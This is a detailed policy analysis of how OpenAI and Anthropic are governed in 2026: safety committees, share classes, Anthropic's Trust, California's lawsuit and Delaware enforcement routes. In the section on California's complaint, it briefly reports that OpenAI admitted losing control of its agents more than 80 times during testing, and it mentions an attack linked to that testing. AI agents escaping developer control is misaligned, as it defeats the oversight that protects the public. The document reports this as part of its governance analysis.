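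There is no public sign that the committee delayed or blocked a release after the attack. It may have privately imposed conditions on Astra or decided that the safeguards were good enough. TechCrunch asked OpenAI what Kolter thought of its approach to safety after the incidents and got no answer, according to an article that Ammon News also ran as *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026).

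OpenAI may also have published less about Astra than it promised. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports a complaint by the Midas Project, a watchdog, that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, and had not done so. The complaint concerns a state safety law, not the 2025 agreements, but such assessments might have helped outsiders judge what the committee accepted.

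### The mission report and California's lawsuit

OpenAI promised to publish a report at least once a year on its progress toward the mission. None had appeared by early December 2026. If the year runs from the restructuring, the report was due by 28 October. OpenAI could argue that it has until the end of the calendar year, because the promise, as the group Not For Private Gain describes it, sets no date. The group wanted the report to explain how the committee learns of incidents, how directors handle their duties to two organizations, and whether the Foundation's board has its own lawyer.

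The attorneys general should have had better information than the public because they met regularly with OpenAI's leaders. The number and content of those meetings are not public, but at least in California, the state did not get the information it wanted from them. Bracy and her co-author Orson Aguilar wrote in July that Attorney General Rob Bonta's office had confirmed an ongoing investigation of OpenAI. In November, Bonta's lawyers complained that OpenAI had answered the state's subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and a few dozen redacted messages.

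Bonta made that complaint in a lawsuit filed in mid-November 2026, which accuses OpenAI of deceptive safety claims and of endangering the public, as Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reported. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, and it blames a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. It also discloses that OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Apart from that admission, this is one side's account, and no court has yet ruled on it.

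The complaint's title page cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not its charity law. Bonta could have brought such a case against a company with no nonprofit above it. He still named the Foundation as a defendant alongside OpenAI Group, and his lawyers treat the two together as "OpenAI".

The Foundation's job is to supervise the company, but it now has to defend itself in the same case. If the company's managers withheld information from the committee, the Foundation's best defense might be to say so, which would hurt the company. Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board and would have to decide whether to make that argument. It therefore now matters in practice whether the Foundation has its own lawyer. Bonta's lawyers also quote a sentence from Christiano's September statement about the risk of losing control, though they attribute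 it to "current and former employees".

Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, has not announced a similar suit, but other states are investigating. In June, New York's attorney general served OpenAI with a subpoena on behalf of 42 states, according to Harvey's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (2026). OpenAI said it was cooperating and took the states' concerns seriously, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026). These officials can demand documents and go to court, but they have no part in choosing OpenAI's directors.

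### Musk's defeat and the planned stock market listing

Musk's lawsuit, the most direct challenge to OpenAI's change from a charity into a business, failed in May 2026, so the restructuring stands. The verdict was only that he had sued too late, and it did not settle whether OpenAI had stayed true to its charitable purpose. The testimony and exhibits were more useful than the verdict as evidence of who controls the company.

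A month later OpenAI filed confidentially with the SEC for a stock market listing. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, reported in July that the shares might start trading in 2027. Some estimates put the company's value as high as $1 trillion. US rules let a company keep its draft prospectus private until shortly before it starts marketing the shares, and no public version of OpenAI's was known by early December. The prospectus should settle several open points, including what happens to the Foundation's Class N stock and which directors OpenAI counts as independent.

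### Selling the stake and keeping the board

The Foundation's Class N stock means it could sell all its ordinary shares and still choose the company's board. Bracy and Aguilar made this central to their request that the SEC demand fuller disclosure before the listing. They added that the Foundation would be the first charity of its kind to take a company it controls public. They also pointed out that the certificate gives the Foundation authority over "safety and security decisions" without defining them, so investors cannot tell how much of the business the directors must run without regard to profit. The SEC was then proposing lighter disclosure rules for the most valuable new listings, and Bracy and Aguilar thought such rules would be dangerous in OpenAI's case.

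Neither the SEC nor OpenAI appears to have replied publicly. OpenAI could reasonably answer the demand for disclosure by saying that a clear warning in the prospectus is enough, since investors have long bought shares in technology companies whose founders control the vote. But founders usually own a lot of stock and lose money when the price falls, whereas the Foundation would not if it had sold all its shares.

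A complete sale is unlikely soon, but the Foundation will probably sell some shares. It held about $167 billion in stock and share rights at the end of 2025 but gave away only about $41 million that year, to more than 200 organizations. EconoTimes reported these figures without naming the document behind them, though their timing fits the Foundation's annual tax return. The Foundation has since planned to spend at least $1 billion in a year, and it has committed $25 billion to curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI, according to Not For Private Gain. Unless it receives dividends or donations, it will have to raise most of that by selling stock. At the 2025 valuation, $25 billion is a little under a fifth of the Foundation's shares, or almost 5 percent of the company.

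The Foundation could also lose shares to the government. OpenAI has proposed that AI companies each give the federal government a 5 percent stake, but has not said whether the stake in OpenAI would come from new shares or from existing ones, including the Foundation's.

If the Foundation sold ordinary shares, it would have less to lose from delaying a model, so its directors might find it easier to be cautious. But it would also have fewer votes to protect the directors it appoints from removal by other stockholders, who need two-thirds of all votes. The table assumes one vote per share and that the Foundation votes against removal.

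| Foundation's ordinary stake | Votes held by others | Share of the others' votes needed to remove a director |
|---|---|---|
| 26% (at the restructuring) | 74% | 90% |
| 21% (after parting with 5 points) | 79% | 84% |
| 13% (after selling half) | 87% | 77% |
| 0% (after selling everything) | 100% | 67% |

Investors would find it almost impossible to assemble 90 percent of the vote, especially once part of the company belongs to thousands of small shareholders who rarely vote. Even 67 percent would be difficult, but a few large funds and Microsoft might reach it if they were angry about a delayed product, and any replacement directors would know why their predecessors had been removed.

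## Anthropic's trust majority and stock market charter, 2026

Anthropic's Trust has had the right to elect four of the company's seven directors since February 2026, according to the newsletter article *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). Nine months later Anthropic sold shares to the public under a new certificate of incorporation, which gives its seven founders a majority of the general stockholder vote.

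### Seven seats, one of them empty

Before the listing, ordinary stockholders still elected three directors. On 7 October loops described the board under the certificate then in force:

| Who elected them | Seats | Directors |
|---|---|---|
| The Trust | 4 | Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell, Vas Narasimhan, one empty seat |
| Common stockholders | 2 | Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei |
| Voting preferred stockholders | 1 | Yasmin Razavi |

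The Trust probably had four directors in office for only a few weeks. Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, joined in April, and Jay Kreps resigned in May, presumably because of a conflict of interest. The trustees had not replaced him more than four months later.

The empty seat mattered because the certificate let the chief executive break ties, as long as he was a director and had no conflict of interest. Suppose the board had voted that summer on a contract giving a large customer early access to a new model. If the two Amodeis and Razavi had voted for it and the Trust's three directors against, Dario Amodei could have broken the three-to-three tie in favor. If the trustees had filled the seat with someone who also opposed the contract, it would have failed four to three.

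Amodei would also have kept his job in a vote to dismiss him. He could not have broken the tie because of his obvious conflict of interest, but the motion would still have failed because three votes out of six are not a majority.

Nobody has reported a vote that split like this, and directors are free to disagree with whoever elected them, so Razavi might have wanted a delay while Hastings opposed it. Still, the Trust had a majority of the board's seats, but the directors it had elected were not a majority of those serving. The trustees could have changed that at any time by electing another director. On the cover of the prospectus, Anthropic likewise states that the Trust's directors will be a majority of the "authorized" members of the board, a count that includes empty seats.

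The certificate had also become more favorable to the Trust. Under the 61 percent rule in the March 2025 version, four directors out of seven, or 57 percent, would still have needed another vote for some decisions. By October 2026 that rule was gone, and the certificate left the investors' director a special say only over certain issues of new stock. loops thought she probably had further powers under the Investors' Rights Agreement, which was then still private. Anthropic later filed an investors' rights agreement with its prospectus, according to Rijo.

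### Five classes of stock

The founders' plan became public in September. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that Anthropic also planned to give employees a special class of stock that would break ties on some corporate issues.

Anthropic filed its S-1 registration statement on 26 October, and its shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November. The final prospectus (424B4) describes five classes of common stock.

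| Class | Main holders | Vote on general matters | Special right | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share, 49.9% in total | None | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | None | Votes on a few specified matters | No |
| F | The Founder LLC (one share) | 50.1% | None | No |
| N | Amazon, Google and other business partners | None, unless the law requires one | Generally becomes Class A when sold to an unaffiliated buyer | Yes |
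| T | The Trust (one share) | None | Elects and removes most of the directors | No |

Anthropic merged the Trust's 1,000 Class T shares into one on 17 September, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The change did not affect the Trust's power.

Anthropic's largest partners hold Class N stock, which gives them no general vote. Amazon owned 14.6 percent of the company after the listing and Google 13.4 percent, together more than a quarter of its economic value. Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and four other technology companies invested another $26 billion alongside the public offering and also received Class N stock. If one of them sells to an outsider, the buyer generally gets voting stock, but the added votes count within the 49.9 percent that all Class A holders share.

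These partners do have contracts that govern when Anthropic can draw on promised money, which deliveries unlock payments, and what happens if it misses its rent for computing equipment. Broadcom agreed to finance up to $42 billion of such rent at 9 percent interest, or 13 percent on notes issued during a "Breach Period". Rijo found that Google could tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, although Anthropic blacked out the targets.

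A long delay to an important model could make such a target harder to meet. Zinner reasonably cautions that these rights do not show that any supplier has used them to pressure the company. The rights still give directors a financial reason to worry about a delay, even though the suppliers cannot vote them out.

### Who elects the directors now

The new charter left the Trust with four seats. The other three are now all filled by a general vote, in which Class F has the majority.

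| | Before the listing | After the listing |
|---|---|---|
| Seats the Trust elects | 4 | 4, one of them with an extra approval |
| Seats common stockholders elect | 2 | None separately |
| Seats preferred stockholders elect | 1 | None separately |
| Seats the general vote elects | None | 3 |

The investors lost the most. They had always elected at least one director, and the 2023 design presented this as part of the bargain. Now a director with an investor's background can serve only if the Founder LLC or the trustees want one. Anthropic warns buyers of Class A stock that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of stockholder votes.

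Zinner reports that one of the Trust's four seats requires an extra approval. If the founders, or a committee they influence, control that approval, the trustees can freely choose only three of the seven directors, a minority. A refusal could then leave the seat empty and recreate the three-to-three board of mid-2026. The approval would be much less of a concern if it only confirmed that the director was independent.

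On matters other than elections, the founders and the Trust can each block some actions that neither can take alone. The table is based on Delaware's default rules and on the assumptions that all four of the Trust's seats are filled and that its directors vote together.

| Decision | The Trust's four directors | The Founder LLC |
|---|---|---|
| Delay a model | Can order it | Cannot, as a stockholder |
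| Dismiss the chief executive | Can do it | Cannot, as a stockholder |
| Sell the company | Can block it | Can block it |
| Amend the certificate | Can block it | Can block it |
| Choose the three general directors | Cannot | Can do it |

A merger would need the support of both the Trust's directors and the Founder LLC. The board has to approve it before stockholders vote, so the Trust's directors can stop it there. If they favor it, the Founder LLC can still defeat it in the stockholder vote with its 50.1 percent.

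The words "as a stockholder" matter because the founders also work at Anthropic. Dario Amodei is chief executive, and Daniela Amodei is president and chairs the board. In those jobs they decide on launches every day without needing Class F, and they keep the jobs for as long as the board wants them to.

### How one share keeps 50.1 percent

Technology founders usually keep control with shares that carry ten votes each. A founder loses votes when she sells stock, and her percentage of the vote shrinks when the company issues more. Class F doesn't have a fixed number of votes, so neither stock sales nor new shares affect its voting power.

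If Class A holders have *v* votes in total, Class F needs (0.501 / 0.499) × *v* votes to hold 50.1% of the two classes' combined vote. For every 1,000 Class A votes, Class F, the founders' share, has about 1,004. If Anthropic doubled the Class A stock to 2,000 votes, Class F would have about 2,008.

Control therefore no longer depends on wealth. Each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares and has pledged to give away 80 percent of their stake. Lichtenberg writes that a founder can give away 98 percent and keep a say over Class F. That would leave 4.8 million shares, about 0.03 percent of the company, worth about $400 million at the offer price of $83.

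For now the founders have more than 50.1 percent of the general vote, because they can also vote their Class A shares. By a rough count, they hold about 14 percent of Class A, which adds 7 points and brings them to about 57 percent. This margin will shrink as they give stock away, unless the founders keep the right to vote it. Anthropic's exhibits include two irrevocable proxies that let Dario Amodei vote shares belonging to charities, so a founder can evidently give away a share's economic value while the company's leadership keeps its vote.

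The Class F share belongs to a company that the seven founders own together, and a majority of the founders who remain decides how the share votes. If there is no majority, it generally votes in the same proportions as Class A.

Suppose three founders want to re-elect a director, three do not, and the seventh won't take a side. Class A holders then vote 600 to 400 in favor. Class F's 1,004 votes split in the same proportion, about 602 to 402, so the total is 1,202 to 802, still 60 percent in favor. A deadlock among the founders therefore leaves the decision to the other stockholders. This is the only situation in which public investors can decide an ordinary election while Class F exists, and even then the founders' own Class A shares count.

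Class F disappears if the Founder LLC has fewer than three founders for 90 days. Five of the seven would have to leave for that to happen. If only four left, the remaining three could still control the general vote. The rule sets no end date, so Class F could last as long as at least three founders stayed.

After that, Class A holders would elect the three general directors. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI*, a Reuters report, explains that the board would then divide into three groups of similar size with staggered three-year terms. An investor who bought a majority of Class A could not replace all three directors at one meeting if each sat in a different group. Companies once adopted staggered boards to resist hostile takeovers, but most large American companies have since dropped them because they also make directors less responsive to stockholders. A defense against takeovers is at least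 consistent with Anthropic's long-stated concern about AI falling into the wrong hands.

The Trust would keep its right to elect a majority of the board after the founders were gone. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, Mowshowitz (2026) expects the founders to largely run Anthropic until then and the Trust to run it afterward.

### Changing or overruling the Trust

The Trust's original design let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the Trust without the trustees' consent. Anthropic's stock market listing seems to have changed who holds that power.

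The certificate itself protects Class T well. The pre-listing version allowed Class T to be converted into ordinary stock only if the Trust and supermajorities of several other classes agreed. Under Delaware's default rules, the board would have to propose any amendment that harmed Class T's special rights, and the amendment would also need a separate Class T vote. As loops had inferred, any way for other stockholders to override the Trust had to be in the trust agreement.

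Anthropic filed that agreement as Exhibit 99.1 to its S-1, and the founders' agreement as Exhibit 99.2. Four days earlier, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, had called the Trust opaque because nobody had disclosed its terms. The filing has made that criticism out of date.

Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees can together overrule the Trust. He says this in half a sentence in his list of takeaways, without a clause number or percentage. His statement is decent evidence that they can overrule the Trust, but it does not establish how hard that would be or whether some changes to the Trust are exempt.

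Other descriptions of Class E fit his reading. The S-1 gives it a vote "only on certain limited matters", which Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, describes as specified protections. Business Standard called Class E a "tie-breaker", and the most likely sides in a tie at Anthropic are the founders and the trustees.

Reuters reports that Anthropic's filing allows for Class T to pass to someone who is not bound by the company's mission, in which case the directors would still have to follow the provisions on Anthropic's public benefit. Anthropic says such provisions are meant to preserve "long-term flexibility if circumstances change". The older certificates called the vote required for an override a "Transfer Approval Threshold", so an override may still work by moving the Class T share to a new holder. The trustees would then keep their titles but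 lose the right to elect directors.

If Mowshowitz is right, the failsafe is no longer meant to protect stockholders, which was the purpose Morley and colleagues gave it. If only the founders and employees need to agree, outside investors would have no part in the decision, although they might benefit from the result.

Even if the rule counted every general vote, no coalition could now reach a majority, let alone a supermajority, without the founders' Class F votes, because everyone else has at most 49.9 percent. The next table compares the founders' estimated 57 percent with different thresholds, assuming Class F counts toward the total. The 75 and 85 percent thresholds come from Anthropic's 2025 certificates and only illustrate what the current rule might be.

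| Share of the general vote required | Votes the founders lack | Share of the other holders' votes they would need |
|---|---|---|
| More than 50% | None | None |
| 75% | 18 points | 42% |
| 85% | 28 points | 65% |

At an 85 percent threshold, the founders would have to persuade most of the other voting stockholders, which would be hard in a public dispute about safety. At 75 percent, the support of a few large funds might be enough. A separate employee vote would either replace the stockholder vote or be required as well, depending on how the clause combines them.

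How much protection the employees would provide depends on what they want. Many joined because of the company's mission and might refuse to strip the Trust of its power after it had delayed a dangerous model. But they also work for the founders and usually own stock whose price a delay could lower. An employee who leaves for a rival loses the Class E stock. This keeps competitors from collecting votes over Anthropic's governance, but it also takes the vote from people who quit in protest and join another AI company.

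### The trustees and their notice to management

The trust agreement provides for five trustees. When Anthropic filed its final prospectus, four were serving:

- Neil Buddy Shah, still the chair
- Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a research group
- Ben Bernanke, an economist who led the US Federal Reserve through the 2008 financial crisis
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security

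Shah is the only one of the original five trustees who remains. Anthropic (2026) announced Bernanke's appointment in July, and Stubbs joined in October. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California judge whom the trustees appointed in January, was no longer a trustee by late October.

In its S-1, Anthropic says the trustees have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The current four cover most of these fields, but none has made a career in AI safety. Paul Christiano, who did, left the Trust in 2024 and now sits on OpenAI's safety committee. Mowshowitz calls the Trust a good governance body and not an AI safety body, which seems right. Bernanke knows a great deal about how institutions fail under pressure, which is more useful for choosing directors than for judging whether a test of a model's abilities was sound.

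The trustees still choose one another by majority vote and can renew their one-year terms without limit. They must first notify the board's nominating and governance committee. Zinner describes no power for the committee to refuse a candidate, but the notice gives it time to argue against one.

Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, sits on the committee that oversees director nominations. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to handle nominations, but it exempts a "controlled company", in which a single holder or group has more than half the votes for directors. Anthropic qualifies because the Trust, a body independent of management, elects most of its directors. Oddly, the Trust's power therefore allows an executive to help oversee nominations.

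The Trust has also begun to comment in public. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) ends with a commentary by the trustees, and Anthropic plans to publish such a report every year, more often than Delaware requires. A trustee who thought the company was breaking its promises could use the commentary to say so, although the company publishes the report.

### Who could hold back a model

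*As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) appeared on the day Anthropic's shares began trading and marked three years since OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman. In it, Stokel-Walker asked who at Anthropic can refuse when commercial and safety interests collide. The filings indicate that the board can. No body outside the board and management appears to have a direct veto over a release.

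According to Popular AI, Anthropic's S-1 explicitly denies the Trust and its trustees any authority to manage the company day to day or set its strategy. They influence the company by choosing directors and giving advice.

The Bilanz article seems to contradict this by describing the Trust as able to block important decisions. It may be referring to the Trust's power to refuse a conversion of its own stock, or counting the four directors' votes as the Trust's. Either reading would be partly accurate, but the trustees themselves still could not stop a launch. The S-1 is also the better source, because Anthropic can be held liable for material falsehoods in it.

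According to loops, the pre-listing certificate required Anthropic to warn the Trust before transferring a sufficiently capable model. The warning would help if Anthropic were about to hand a powerful model to another company. But an ordinary launch, in which customers use a model that stays on Anthropic's computers, might not count as a transfer.

Suppose managers plan to release a model in ten days, and the trustees learn that a test has gone badly. They can call their four directors and ask for a board meeting. If all four agree to wait, they outvote the other three and the release stops. If two of them disagree, the trustees can remove those two and elect replacements, but the replacements would have to read the evidence, meet and vote before the release. Because this is a clumsy way to stop a release, the trustees' power is much stronger if they have chosen the right people beforehand.

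The board also has a safety and risk committee, whose members are Narasimhan and Liddell. The Trust elected both, so the committee is more independent of the founders than the nominating committee is. Narasimhan works in an industry that must show regulators a drug is safe before selling it, and Liddell is a former White House official. The Reuters report names the two members but doesn't mention any power to halt a release. If the board gave the committee that power by an ordinary resolution, the board could also revoke it.

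OpenAI's arrangement is stronger on this one point, because its Safety and Security Committee can order the company to hold back a model. Three of the committee's five members could halt a launch against the wishes of the company's whole board, at least until someone replaced them, while a cautious minority of Anthropic's directors cannot block a decision. Anthropic's directors are better placed to be independent, however, because only the two Amodeis are known to be executives and no director needs to serve on two boards.

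### Protection for the mission or for the founders

Anthropic justifies Class F by saying that its founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Investors who paid $83 a share will want growth, and some will object when the company spends money on safety or turns customers away. Under Class F, they cannot replace any directors over those decisions. Popular AI accepts that this could protect long-term research from demands for faster returns.

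The 80 percent pledge makes the argument a little stronger. A founder who intends to give most of the stock away has less to gain personally from a higher price, though the size of the gift still depends on that price. The founders could also have taken much more control. At many technology companies the holders of the special shares elect the entire board, while at Anthropic they elect three of the seven directors.

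Founder control has become common enough that Anthropic did not need an unusual justification for it. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Since 1980, technology companies with multiple classes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4. Companies that can insist on such terms tend to be the ones investors most want, which could explain much of the difference. The returns may reassure investors, but they don't measure whether founders with secure votes take more care with dangerous products.

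The argument against Class F is that it protects the founders' view of the mission, however that view changes. Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as a plan to have AI systems improve their successors, because Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals otherwise. He also finds that Anthropic will not slow the frontier of AI on its own and wants any such effort to cover the whole industry. Anthropic's judgments may be sound, but outsiders would want someone other than the founders to be able to question them. The founders set up the Trust in 2023 partly because they expected commercial pressure to affect their own decisions. Owning a controlling vote does not relieve that pressure when the company has about $900 billion in commitments, nearly all for computing.

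Both cases are right about part of the structure. Class F makes the Trust safer from investors, who can no longer form any majority without the founders, but it also gives the founders more weight in any override that counts general votes. Protection from the founders has to come from the trustees, who must keep their four seats filled with people willing to vote against the chief executive, and from whatever the trust agreement requires before anyone can take those seats away. If Mowshowitz has read that requirement correctly, Anthropic's employees would decide a serious dispute between the founders and the Trust. OpenAI's employees were in a similar position in November 2023, though without any special stock, and most of them sided with the chief executive.

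## Who can enforce these documents

If Anthropic's managers refused to seat a director the Trust had elected, the trustees could ask Delaware's Court of Chancery to confirm the election under section 225 of the Delaware Code. The court hears such cases quickly, and the judge would mainly have to read the certificate of incorporation. The OpenAI Foundation could do the same if OpenAI Group turned away one of its directors.

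A complaint that directors ignored the company's purpose is much harder to win. Few people have the right to bring one, and the law protects most of the decisions they would challenge.

### Suing the directors of a public benefit corporation

The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires directors to balance the interests of the people the company affects, but only stockholders can sue to enforce this requirement. It does not create a duty to the affected people. For example, if criminals use a newly released AI model to shut down a town's water supply, the residents may be able to sue for their losses under ordinary law, but they cannot sue the developer's directors for failing to weigh their safety against revenue.

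To sue over balancing, stockholders must also together own at least 2 percent of the company's shares on the day they sue, under Section 367. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, $2 million of stock is enough when that is less than 2 percent. The older version, Delaware Code's *Derivative suits* (2019), referred only to derivative suits, in which stockholders sue on the company's behalf. A 2020 amendment extended the minimum to every type of suit, so plaintiffs cannot avoid it by suing in their own names.

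Anthropic (2026) priced its shares at $83 in November. At that price, a plaintiff needs 24,097 shares to reach $2 million. Two percent of the 1.127 billion shares that Anthropic (2026) reported selling in the offering would be 22.5 million shares, worth about $1.9 billion, and two percent of the whole company would be even more. The listing therefore made it much cheaper to qualify.

| Company | Test that applies | Rough value of the stock needed |
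|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in May 2026, unlisted, valued at $965 billion | 2% | $19.3 billion |
| Anthropic at its offer price | $2 million | $2 million |
| OpenAI Group in October 2025, unlisted, valued at about $500 billion | 2% | $10 billion |

Amazon and Google could sue Anthropic's directors even though they hold non-voting stock, because the statute's threshold is based on shares rather than votes. The trustees probably could not sue over balancing on their own, because their single Class T share has no claim on profits and would be hard to value at $2 million. At OpenAI Group, Microsoft and the Foundation each hold far more than 2 percent of the shares, though the Foundation has little reason to sue directors it can dismiss.

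A plaintiff in a derivative suit must also have owned stock when the directors made the disputed decision. An advocacy group that bought 24,097 shares the day after a reckless launch could not bring a derivative suit over that launch.

The bigger obstacle is the safe harbor for directors who make an informed and disinterested decision that a person of sound judgment could approve. Suppose Anthropic's directors read a report that a model gives real help with cyberattacks, discuss it for two hours, and release the model because they think the safeguards are good enough. They all own stock that will probably rise, but under section 365 owning stock does not by itself create a conflict of interest, so they would almost certainly win a lawsuit over the release. A plaintiff would have a better case if the directors had never seen the report, or if one of them owned part of a customer that was waiting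 for the model.

Even a successful plaintiff would probably not make the directors pay. Delaware companies can exempt directors from damages for carelessness, though not for disloyalty or bad faith. Under Section 365, a director who has no conflict of interest but fails to balance the required interests has not been disloyal or acted in bad faith for this purpose, unless the certificate provides otherwise. An order delaying the release would be more useful, but the plaintiff would have to learn of the release beforehand, and companies often announce a model on the day they release it.

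Stockholders could also sue over safety if directors fail to make a good-faith effort to oversee the risks that are critical to the business, as Delaware law requires. In 2019 the state's supreme court let a stockholder sue the directors of the ice cream maker Blue Bell, who had no system for monitoring food safety before contaminated products killed three people. The $2 million minimum for claims about balancing probably would not apply to such a suit. But OpenAI and Anthropic both have board safety committees, so it would be hard to argue that their directors made no effort.

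### The one decided case

*Drakes Landing Associates v. Tilden Park Capital Management*, the MPower case of July 2026, is so far the only Delaware ruling on what the directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) owe in a sale of control. Morrison Foerster (2026) reports that the court dismissed the complaint with prejudice, so the stockholders cannot file it again.

The plaintiffs had conceded that the committee of directors was independent and disinterested. *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (Greco and Guarnera, 2026) explains that challenging only the committee's search for a better price was not enough to overcome the safe harbor. By the same logic, an investor who complained only about revenue lost to a delayed model would probably lose. A plaintiff who complained only that the directors had neglected the mission might also lose, because the directors could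 answer that they had weighed it against other things.

Courts normally scrutinize a sale of control more closely than everyday decisions. The judge, Nathan Cook, suggested that they might apply a version of that scrutiny to PBCs, asking whether the directors had struck a balance within a reasonable range, but he left the question open because he could decide the case on the safe harbor. If a later court adopted the stricter test, it would help plaintiffs who objected to the sale of an AI company to a careless buyer, but would do little for those who objected to a product launch, which is an ordinary business decision.

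Greco and Guarnera advise boards to record in their minutes that they considered all three interests. The advice is sensible, but it shows how little a well-advised board must do to meet the duty, because the minutes could be nearly identical whether the directors had delayed a model or released it.

### Why stockholders may not sue for safety

A right to sue is useful to the public only if someone who holds it wants what the public wants. If an investor with $2 million of Anthropic stock wins an order that delays a model, and the share price falls 5 percent, the investor loses $100,000 plus any legal fees, while other people get the benefit of the delay.

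Damages in a derivative suit are also poorly suited to enforcing safety, because they go to the company and compensate it for its own loss. If a dangerous model hurt thousands of people but made a large profit, the company might have no loss to recover.

Some stockholders care about more than the share price. Employees who joined for the mission may hold enough shares to sue, and so may the charities that will receive much of the founders' stock under their 80 percent pledge. But both have a reason to hold back, because the employees would be suing their employer's directors and the charities would be suing a company run by their donors. An investor who wants less caution has no such reason and can meet the $2 million test just as easily.

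Under the mission-only rule, OpenAI Group's directors are not supposed to balance competing interests at all when deciding safety and security issues. A stockholder who could show that revenue had influenced such a decision might argue that neither the safe harbor nor the minimum holding requirement applies, because both concern balancing. No court has considered this argument, but if it succeeded, a stockholder with a single share could sue.

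### What the attorneys general can do at OpenAI

Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on OpenAI Group's board. They owe no duties directly to the public as directors of the company, but as directors of the Foundation they owe duties to its "public beneficiaries", as OpenAI accepted in paragraph 5 of its memorandum with the California Attorney General. The state can enforce those duties by challenging the directors' conduct at the Foundation, for instance if the Foundation's safety committee learned of a serious danger and let a launch go ahead.

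Delaware's attorney general can bring such a case because the Foundation is a Delaware charity. Her Statement of No Objection is not a contract, so a broken commitment would not automatically give her a contract claim. She would more likely argue that the broken commitment shows the directors breached their charitable duties, or that OpenAI won her non-objection with a promise it did not keep.

California can rely on both charity law and a contract. In the memorandum's recitals, OpenAI agreed to a description of the attorney general's authority that covers nonprofits from other states that operate in California, "such as the NFP". That would make it awkward for OpenAI to argue that California has little power over a Delaware charity. Paragraph 6 also requires the Foundation's board to ensure that the Foundation carries out its charitable purpose, so a failure to do so would break the contract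 as well as charity law.

California and OpenAI agreed that the Superior Court in San Francisco would decide disputes about the memorandum, but the memorandum does not specify a remedy if OpenAI breaks a promise. It sets no fine and no deadline for fixing a breach, and it has no clause letting the state reverse the restructuring or stop a release while a case is pending. Ordinary contract law would therefore determine the remedy. California would struggle to show that it had lost money, so it would probably ask the court to order OpenAI to keep its promise rather than pay damages.

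A court can easily enforce some of the promises with an order. If OpenAI does not publish its annual mission report, a judge can order it to do so by a certain date. A judge would find it much harder to write an order enforcing paragraph 12, in which OpenAI promises to keep taking measures to reduce risks to teenagers "and others", because almost any measure would count.

The memorandum may also be hard to enforce against the for-profit company, OpenAI Group, because its only parties are the attorney general and the nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc. (the Foundation). OpenAI's lawyer signed only on the nonprofit's behalf. Many of the promises concern what OpenAI Group will do, but the company could argue that it never agreed to them. The state would then have to sue the Foundation for failing to control the company. The safety committee's approval right has a similar weakness because it depends on a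 contract between the Foundation and the company. The state is entitled to a copy of that contract, but the memorandum gives it no right to sue under it.

Outsiders probably cannot enforce the memorandum, because its terms apply only to the parties. They also cannot stop the parties from ending it. OpenAI needs the attorney general's written consent to leave, but a later attorney general friendlier to the company could give it. No clause requires a court's approval or an announcement. Charity law would still apply, and Bonta reserved all his rights under it.

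The attorneys general are better placed to stop a change of structure than a model release. California's attorney general gets 21 days' notice before the Foundation agrees to give up control of the company, which is enough time to ask a judge for a temporary order. The memorandum requires no notice of a model release, so officials would usually hear about a dangerous one when everyone else did, unless the company had mentioned it at a quarterly meeting.

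Bonta's lawsuit of November 2026 suggests that unfair competition and public nuisance laws may be easier to use, because they apply to the company directly and do not require proof of what the directors considered. The case does not ask a court to enforce the nonprofit's control, though it may still affect how OpenAI tests its models.

### Who can hold Anthropic's trustees to their purpose

In 2023, Morley and colleagues wrote that the Trust's enforcers were Anthropic itself and groups of stockholders who had owned enough of the company for long enough. The current terms are in the trust agreement that Anthropic filed in October 2026, and they may differ from that description.

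Neither Anthropic nor its large stockholders have much reason to complain that the trustees are too timid. Anthropic's board would normally decide whether to sue, but the trustees elect most of the board, so the directors would be suing the people who can dismiss them. Large stockholders are more independent, but they are more likely to object when the directors elected by the trustees give up revenue.

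In 2026 the trustees left one of the Anthropic board seats they fill empty for more than four months, so the directors they had elected were not a majority of those serving. If that breached the trustees' duty to use their powers for the Trust's purpose, a member of the public had no way to enforce the duty. Anthropic's executives gained influence from the vacancy, and investors had no obvious reason to want it filled.

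Since August 2025, Delaware has placed fiduciary duties on a purpose trust's enforcers, which offers a little protection against stockholders who sue for their own benefit. A group that sued the trustees only to raise the share price might be breaching those duties. If the trust agreement waives them, however, the group could act purely in its own interest.

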